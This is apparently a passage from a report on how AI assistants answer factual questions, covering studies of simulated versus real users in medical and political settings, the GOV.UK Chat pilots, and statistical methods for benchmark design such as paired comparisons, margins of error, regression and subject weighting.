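A simulated user has fewer chances to behave unrealistically when looking up a fact than when returning an order, solving a maths problem or writing a blog post. A question like "Can I give honey to my eight-month-old?" already contains almost everything the assistant needs. The error rates from shopping tasks therefore should not be applied to single factual questions.

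The way people write is more likely to matter in both settings. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, found that simulated users write long, complete requests, while real users write brief ones and rely on the earlier conversation for context. Where real users' queries found few relevant passages, a simulator overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant tested with simulated users could therefore get better pages to work with than it would with real users.

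In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) asked people to answer 396 benchmark questions with a chatbot's help, a task closer to fact-finding. A chatbot's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. Training a simulator on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its results and people's on new questions by more than 20 points, so real conversations can improve a simulator even for questions with one right answer.

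None of these comparisons measured whether cited pages supported an assistant's claims. It is still unknown whether results from simulated users predict how well grounded answers to real people will be.

### Medical decisions in the Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a good answer may not help its user. In 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what care the patient needed and which conditions might be the cause. Doctors had written the ten descriptions and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

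The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or familiar websites. They also tested the models alone and with simulated patients. The 47% in the table comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
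|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

People did not give the models enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A relevant condition came up in the models' answers in about 69% of all conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario.

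Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. The share of cases with a relevant condition fell from about 69% in the conversations to less than 34.5% in the final answers, a larger drop than in the first step.

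The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Most of these problems did not appear with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play every patient, with instructions to use plain language, keep messages short and assume no medical knowledge. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, while real people varied much more. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing care and no higher at naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and simulated and real scores for naming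 conditions could still be modestly related.

The models are old, but a newer one would not necessarily close the gap. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. Those models received complete cases, so even a large improvement would not have shown that patients could use the advice.

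An assistant could recover some of the missing information by asking for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors do this when they take a patient's history. It cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

### Political knowledge

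People learned from chatbots in an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics with either web search or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) before rating the statements again.

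People believed true statements more and false statements less on topics they had researched than on topics they had not. The improvement was almost the same whether they used a chatbot or search. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search users.

The similarity between chatbots and search is less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the study's statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between the two methods was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The benefit of chatbots could have been about a third smaller than that of search, or about half larger. Luettgau and colleagues note that this range includes all the differences they had defined as negligible. To show that the methods were equivalent, the whole range would have to fall within those negligible differences.

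In a second experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned compared with ordinary GPT-4o. The sessions were short and the chatbots could not search the web, so the experiment provides little evidence about poor citations or the effects of months of use.

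### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

Public pilots can show what people ask when nobody gives them a task. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two trials of an assistant that answers only from guidance on GOV.UK. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 through an app.

Some people worded their questions too vaguely for the assistant to answer with confidence, so the team had it ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. The measured accuracy of its answers rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, partly because of newer models. If the 90% covers only answered questions, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Many answers marked inaccurate covered only part of the question.

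In the app trial, 73% of survey respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people responded, so the true figures could easily be more than ten points higher or lower. Some users said the answers helped them decide what to do next, but the Government Digital Service does not report whether they claimed the right benefit or filled in the right form. Others wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, and a test made up only of general questions would not reveal that need.

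### Why good answers helped in one setting and not another

The medical and political results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The political experiment measured people's beliefs before and after they did research, so it could show that they had learned something. The medical trial did not record what participants would have decided without help, so chatbots may have improved their decisions without the trial detecting it. Chatbots did about as well as people's usual ways of finding information on political knowledge and choosing care, and clearly worse only on naming medical conditions.

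Users also had to do more in the medical task than in the political one. In the political experiment, the researchers supplied the topics, and a chatbot's statement about immigration could directly change a person's rating of a claim about immigration. Medical participants had to decide which symptoms mattered, choose between several possible conditions and then decide on care. They could lose the benefit of a good answer at any of these steps.

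GOV.UK Chat makes some of those steps easier by asking for missing details and linking to the official page. This may explain why its users found it helpful, but the pilots had no comparison group. A direct test would be to give half the participants in a medical trial a complete question to paste into the chatbot and let the other half write their own. If missing details cause much of the failure, the first group should do better. Any remaining gap between that group and the model alone would come from how people read and use the answer.

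## How benchmarks should handle differences between subjects and users

Studies with real people take too long to repeat for every new assistant, so most comparisons will keep relying on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. A single average score can hide poor performance on one subject or for one group of users. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) discusses measuring and reporting performance separately for each group of people instead. The same approach works for subjects and for each combination of subject and user group, which statisticians call a cell.

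A sound design has five steps:

1. Define the population of questions that the benchmark should represent.
2. Draw a sample of questions within each subject.
3. Ask each question under every persona, and also with no persona.
4. Repeat the runs to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
5. Report a score for every cell, with its margin of error.

### Choosing the questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A score on 100 health questions is useful only for what it suggests about the health questions that people might ask. Benchmark designers therefore need to define the population specifically, for example as "health questions that UK adults asked chatbots in 2026". Chatbot companies' logs would be the best source of questions, but outsiders rarely have access to them.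 Public substitutes such as search suggestions and forum posts leave out some questions and some people.

Taking a fixed number of questions from each subject ensures that small subjects have enough questions and stops the mix of subjects from changing the score by chance. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of maths problems from a larger collection. Ordinary 95% margins of error contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

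Comparisons between languages should also account for the mix of subjects in each test. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), more than half of the English knowledge test MMLU covers the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model could score differently on the two tests even if it handled both languages equally well.

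### Asking the same question as different users

If every persona gets the same questions, a difference between personas cannot come from one of them getting harder questions. Pairing the answers to each question also makes the comparison more precise. For example, an assistant could answer the same 200 questions twice, once with no persona and once for a user who says they have little schooling.

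| | Right with persona | Wrong with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 150 | 16 |
| Wrong without persona | 4 | 30 |

Accuracy falls from 83% to 77%. If a tester treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the 95% margin on this 6-point fall is about 8 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Comparing the answers question by question reduces the margin to about 4 points, because the 180 questions with the same result both times no longer add noise. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision because it needs no extra data.

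Some of the 20 changed results would probably have changed anyway if the assistant had answered again. Asking the question twice without a persona shows how many. Chance changes are equally likely in either direction, so the evidence of a persona effect is the imbalance between the 16 changes in one direction and the 4 in the other.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, used a paired design to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They put each of 30 questions into six varieties of English at four levels of polish, from correct punctuation to typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. Rufus gave incorrect answers more often to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English.

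The pairing also helped the researchers find a cause. Rufus answered 6% of product questions incorrectly when they contained the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" Without the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 69% of the time and searched for other products instead. Leaving out the verb is a regular feature of African American and Singaporean English.

A pair is informative only if its two versions differ in only one way. Harvey and colleagues examined an older collection of tweets in African American English, which paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers had often removed swear words and made the text more formal, so a model might react differently to the two versions because of their tone, not their dialect. Adding a persona also makes the prompt longer. Replacing the persona with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such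 as one about the weather, would show how much of the effect comes from extra text alone. Even a perfect pair measures only the effect of a cue, since simulated users may not write as real people do.

### How much repeated runs help

An assistant can give different answers to the same question, and *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller separates this variation from the variation between questions:

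variance of the score = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the assistant answers each one. B is the variation between questions, because some are harder than others, and W is the variation between repeated answers to the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only W's contribution to the variance. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from questions the assistant never gets right to ones it always does, W is twice as large as B. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

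Running each question four times would shrink the margin of error by about 29%, while asking four times as many questions would halve it. A few repeats are enough to measure chance variation, and after that the budget is better spent on new questions. If an assistant searches the web, the repeats should fall on different days, as in Full Fact's daily tests, because the pages it finds can change.

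### What 20 claims can establish

For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent questions. With 20 questions and a true rate of 70%, the margin is about 20 points, so a score anywhere from 50% to 90% would be unsurprising. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 80 questions, and reducing it to 5 takes more than 320. Estimating the gap between two subjects to within 10 points takes more questions than estimating a single rate that precisely, about 160 in each subject.

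The formula is unreliable for small cells. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives a margin of zero, which implies that the assistant is never wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 84% to 100% for the same result. The paper also advises treating each subtask separately, because a benchmark with thousands of questions may have only a few dozen in each.

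Asking each question in several ways does not solve the problem. The five-topic comparison had 120 answers per topic from each assistant, but they came from six wordings of only 20 claims, and answers about the same claim tend to be similar. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of wordings per claim, and r is the correlation between results for the same claim, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. The table shows this for 120 answers at a true rate of 70%.

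| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 120 | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 34 | 15 points |
| 0.74 | 4.7 | 26 | 18 points |
| 1 | 6.0 | 20 | 20 points |

The correlation of 0.74 comes from Qiu, who tested a small language model on maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. In the second case, margins of error that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. At a correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten variants of each problem would reduce the variation by only about 2%. The correlation for web-connected chatbots could be quite different, but a tester can estimate it from earlier results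 or from a pilot. Qiu suggests using several variants of each of at least 15 questions in the pilot.

The main result of the five-topic comparison passes this check. GPT-5's credible groundedness was 18 points lower on local claims than on health, and the two published margins combine to about 6 points. If those margins treated all 120 answers as independent, and the extra wordings added no information, the correct margin would be about 15 points. The gap is still larger than that, as it is for the other three assistants. GPT-5's 4-point gap in total groundedness does not pass, because its margin could be more than 7 points. However, these margins assume a random sample of claims, and Vykopal and colleagues chose theirs by hand.

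The paper's comparison of user types needs a new analysis. The researchers asked about the same claims in both roles, so a paired test would be more precise than checking whether two separate margins of error overlap. The paper includes a significance test for the two roles, but its figures appear to come from a copying error. It gives a difference of 8.7 points in credible groundedness, although the published averages differ by only about 1.3 points. The table also gives the same figure as the difference in total groundedness between GPT-4o and Qwen Chat. The paper has no scores for combinations of topic and role, so it cannot show whether believers get worse answers only on some topics.

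When a benchmark asks the same question in several wordings, a tester can calculate margins of error by resampling whole questions, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). These margins don't account for errors by the judge model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions does not reduce the uncertainty from disagreement between judges.

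### A regression for subjects and users

A regression can estimate the effects of subject and persona together:

score = μ + subject + persona + (subject × persona) + question + remainder

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall average |
| Subject | How far a subject is above or below that average across all personas |
| Persona | How far a persona is above or below it across all subjects |
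| Subject × persona | The interaction, or how far a cell differs from what its subject and persona predict separately |
| Question | How easy or hard a particular question is for everyone, compared with others in its subject |
| Remainder | Everything else, including chance variation between runs |

The interaction term is most useful for finding users whose results differ from the average. In the earlier example of drug-safety and municipal questions in English and Turkish, the average effects of subject and language are both zero, so a regression without the interaction would predict 80% in all four cells. A regression with the interaction predicts 90% for drug questions in English and 70% for drug questions in Turkish.

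Including a term for the question in the regression keeps the precision gained by comparing answers to the same question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. In that comparison, a regression with a term for the subject but not for the question lost about as much precision as discarding three in ten questions. If the assistant answers each question several times under each persona, the regression also needs a term for each combination of question and persona, or it will count the repeated answers as independent evidence.

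For right-or-wrong answers, a logistic regression is usually more suitable. It works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Using odds instead of percentages can change whether an interaction appears. Suppose a persona lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on health questions and from 60% to 40% on local ones. In percentage points, the drop is twice as large on local questions. But the odds fall by five-ninths in both cases, from 9 to 4 on health and from 1.5 to 0.67 on local questions. If a benchmark publishes the percentage for every cell, readers can calculate the difference on either scale.

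A benchmark that makes many comparisons can also produce false alarms. Comparing three personas with the neutral prompt in each of five subjects takes 15 comparisons. If no persona had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In Mandujano Reyes's data, five of 15 differences between models were significant before this correction and three after it. If benchmark designers name the most important comparisons in advance, fewer need correcting.

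### When one subject has harder questions

The regression cannot separate how hard a subject is for assistants from how hard its test questions are. Each question belongs to one subject, so any difference in how the researchers chose questions for each subject becomes part of that subject's score. Comparisons between personas avoid this problem because all personas share the same questions.

Vykopal and colleagues used 20 local claims, six of which name an event from the first half of 2025, such as a missile strike or an air crash, while none of their health claims do. The local claims also include broad political judgements, such as whether adopting the euro leads to economic decline. An assistant might therefore do worse on the local claims because they are newer or vaguer, even if place makes no difference.

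One solution is to match questions across subjects by age, format and the number of facts they require. Another is to measure a question's difficulty by how well other systems do on it. Qiu did this for coding tasks from 12 software projects and found that differences between projects explained a median of 3.4% of the variation in results, but only 1.2% after adjusting for difficulty.

Adjusting for difficulty can also remove the effect that a benchmark is meant to measure. Local questions may be hard because few web pages contain the answers. If a tester keeps only local questions that are as easy as the health questions, the results will overstate how well assistants serve people who ask about their town. Testers should therefore match questions on the features they chose themselves, such as age and format, but not on how much information about the answer is on the web. They can then publish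 both the raw and the matched comparison.

#### Search engines as a baseline

Comparing an assistant with an ordinary search engine can help show whether it does worse on a subject because few pages contain the answers or because it fails to use them. Suppose the top ten search results contain the right answer to 95% of health questions and 65% of local ones, while the assistant gets 90% and 60% right. The assistant is 5 points behind the search results in both subjects, so the 30-point gap between subjects mostly reflects what the search can find. If the results contained 95% of the answers in both subjects, the gap would instead come from the assistant's failure to use them.

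*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared ordinary Google results with those of five AI search systems, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google Search with Gemini and AI Overviews. Such comparisons work well for studying which sources each system chooses. They can't compare groundedness directly, because a list of links contains no claims of its own. Checking whether the right answer appears somewhere in the results also favours the search engine, as it did in NPR's propaganda test. A trial with people is needed to show which tool leaves them better informed.

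### Abstentions and outdated questions

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing can only raise the assistant's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes giving the assistant a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a target of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the assistant's expected score only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

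| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with a 4-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Assistant D | 70 | 5 | 25 | 70% | 50 |

Assistant C has the higher accuracy, but D would be the safer choice for questions about drug doses. A tester can set a different confidence target for each subject, such as 90% for drug doses, where a wrong answer would lose 9 points, and 50% for restaurant opening hours, where it would lose 1.

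*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same 4-point penalty but leaves it out of the prompt to measure the products' default behavior. Leaving it out is better for testing everyday use, because ordinary users don't announce a penalty.

Even with a good penalty, a single score combines the ability to answer correctly with the ability to abstain otherwise. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, also measures how often a model abstains when it fails to give the right answer. This rate is 25 out of 30, or 83%, for assistant D and zero for C. Reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in every cell would also show whether a persona leads to false answers or only to more refusals. When the right response is to say that nobody knows, an abstention should count as correct.

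A benchmark's answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable share of the questions in five widely used factuality benchmarks were outdated. An answer key from 2023 would mark an assistant wrong for giving Minnesota's current rule on absentee-ballot witnesses. Answers go out of date faster in some subjects than in others, so an old key will lower scores on voting rules more than on infant feeding and create a false gap between them. Each reference answer therefore needs a source, the date of the last check and a date for the next one. A benchmark can use a stable set of questions to track changes over time and a fresh set to test current information. Every assistant should answer the fresh questions on the same days.

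### How weights decide the ranking

Suppose assistant A scores 90 on health questions and 60 on local questions, while assistant B scores 82 and 75. Which one is better overall depends on how much weight each subject gets.

| Method | Weights (health, local) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | 80%, 20% | **84.0** | 80.6 |
| Equal | 50%, 50% | 75.0 | **78.5** |
| By use and harm, if a health error does three times the harm | 92%, 8% | **87.7** | 81.5 |
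| By use and harm, if a local error does three times the harm | 57%, 43% | 77.1 | **79.0** |
| Worst cell | None | 60.0 | **75.0** |

**Weighting by use** estimates how well an assistant will answer a typical question, which is what most buyers want to know. But it gives little weight to rare questions and small groups of users, however serious the errors. It can also hide failures that drive people away. If people stop asking local questions because the answers are so poor, those questions count for less and the assistant's score rises.

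**Weighting by harm** counts errors more heavily when they hurt people, such as a wrong drug dose or a wrong voting deadline. But somebody has to decide how many wrong restaurant recommendations are as bad as one wrong dose. People will disagree, and a company could choose weights that favour its own product. An independent panel could set the weights before testing begins.

**Equal weighting** needs no usage data or judgements about harm, but it depends on how the benchmark divides the subjects. If the designers split health into medicines, nutrition and vaccines but kept local questions as one subject, health would make up three-quarters of the score. With the same scores in all three health subjects, A would then win by 82.5 to 80.3. Equal weights can also give a few questions too much influence. In *NFTBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, weighting every cell equally increased the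 influence of a cell with only three tasks. One model fell from fourth place to sixth, although the top three stayed the same.

Reporting the worst cell prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a group that gets poor answers. However, the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If an assistant's true accuracy were 80% in each of ten cells, and each cell had 20 questions, the lowest score would average about 66%. With 200 questions per cell, it would average about 76%. Adding cells lowers it further, so an assistant would look worse on a more thorough benchmark. Testers can correct for this by retesting the worst cell with new questions and reporting the second result.

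Scores that give extra weight to poor results can have the same weakness, even if they don't report a worst cell. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a 498-task benchmark scored this way. The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a system's score, and for one system a single task carried about a third.

Weights affect a benchmark's ranking only when assistants have different strengths. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, no model moved by more than one place under any alternative weighting. But *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of the pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sport. A benchmark should therefore publish its ranking under several sets of weights. Publishing the cell scores is the first priority,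 because readers can use them to calculate the ranking under any set of weights.

### The cost of many cells

A benchmark with five subjects, three personas and a neutral prompt has 20 cells. With 100 questions per subject and three runs of each prompt, testers must collect 6,000 answers from each chatbot. But they need only 500 questions and reference answers, since they reuse them for every persona and the neutral prompt. Writing and checking those by hand is likely to cost much more than collecting more chatbot answers.

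With 100 questions, the margin of error in each cell would be about 9 points at a true rate of 70%. For the paired comparison between a persona and the neutral prompt, it would be about 6 points if one answer in ten changed. These margins are narrow enough to find large problems in particular cells, but not small ones. A cheaper version could drop some repeats or test fewer personas, but cutting questions would widen every margin.

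Some cells will stay small, for example if few suitable questions exist in a language. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, divided 5,000 hospital patients by sex, age and ethnicity into 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten people. Their regression uses information from related groups and pulls unreliable scores towards what the wider pattern predicts. It was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups.

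Suppose a cell with 20 questions scores 50%, but its subject and persona together predict 74%. If the method weights both figures equally, the adjusted score is 62%. This will usually be closer to the truth. But if the assistant does fail half of all questions of this kind, the adjustment hides part of the problem that the benchmark was meant to find. Testers should publish the raw score and the number of questions beside the adjusted score, and write more questions for any cell where the two scores differ widely.

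### When people need one number

Someone choosing an assistant for a council website or a hospital has to pick one, and a table of 20 cells doesn't by itself show which is best. An overall score is reasonable if its weights match how the assistant will be used. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives an example in which the best model on a general mix of questions came second on a set designed for a legal chatbot. A council that expects mostly questions about local services could give those questions most of the weight.

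People use a public ranking for different purposes, so its headline score should come with the weights and the point at which the order changes. A leads B by 8 points on health and trails by 15 on local questions, so A has the higher overall score only if health makes up more than about 65% of the weight. Readers can apply that threshold without knowing any statistics. The benchmark can also set a minimum score for every cell, so that no assistant can lead the ranking while giving one group of users dangerous advice.
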